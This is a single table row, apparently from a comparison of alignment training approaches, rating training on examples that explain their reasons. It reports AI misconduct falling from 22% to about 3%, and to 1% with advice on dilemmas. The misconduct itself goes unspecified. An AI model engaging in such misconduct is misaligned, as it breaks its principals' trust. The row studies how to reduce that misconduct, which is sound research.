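| **Examples that explain reasons** | Carefully written responses based on clear principles | Misconduct fell from 22% to about 3%, and to 1% with advice on dilemmas | Promising, but untested on honest feedback and often narrow in practice |
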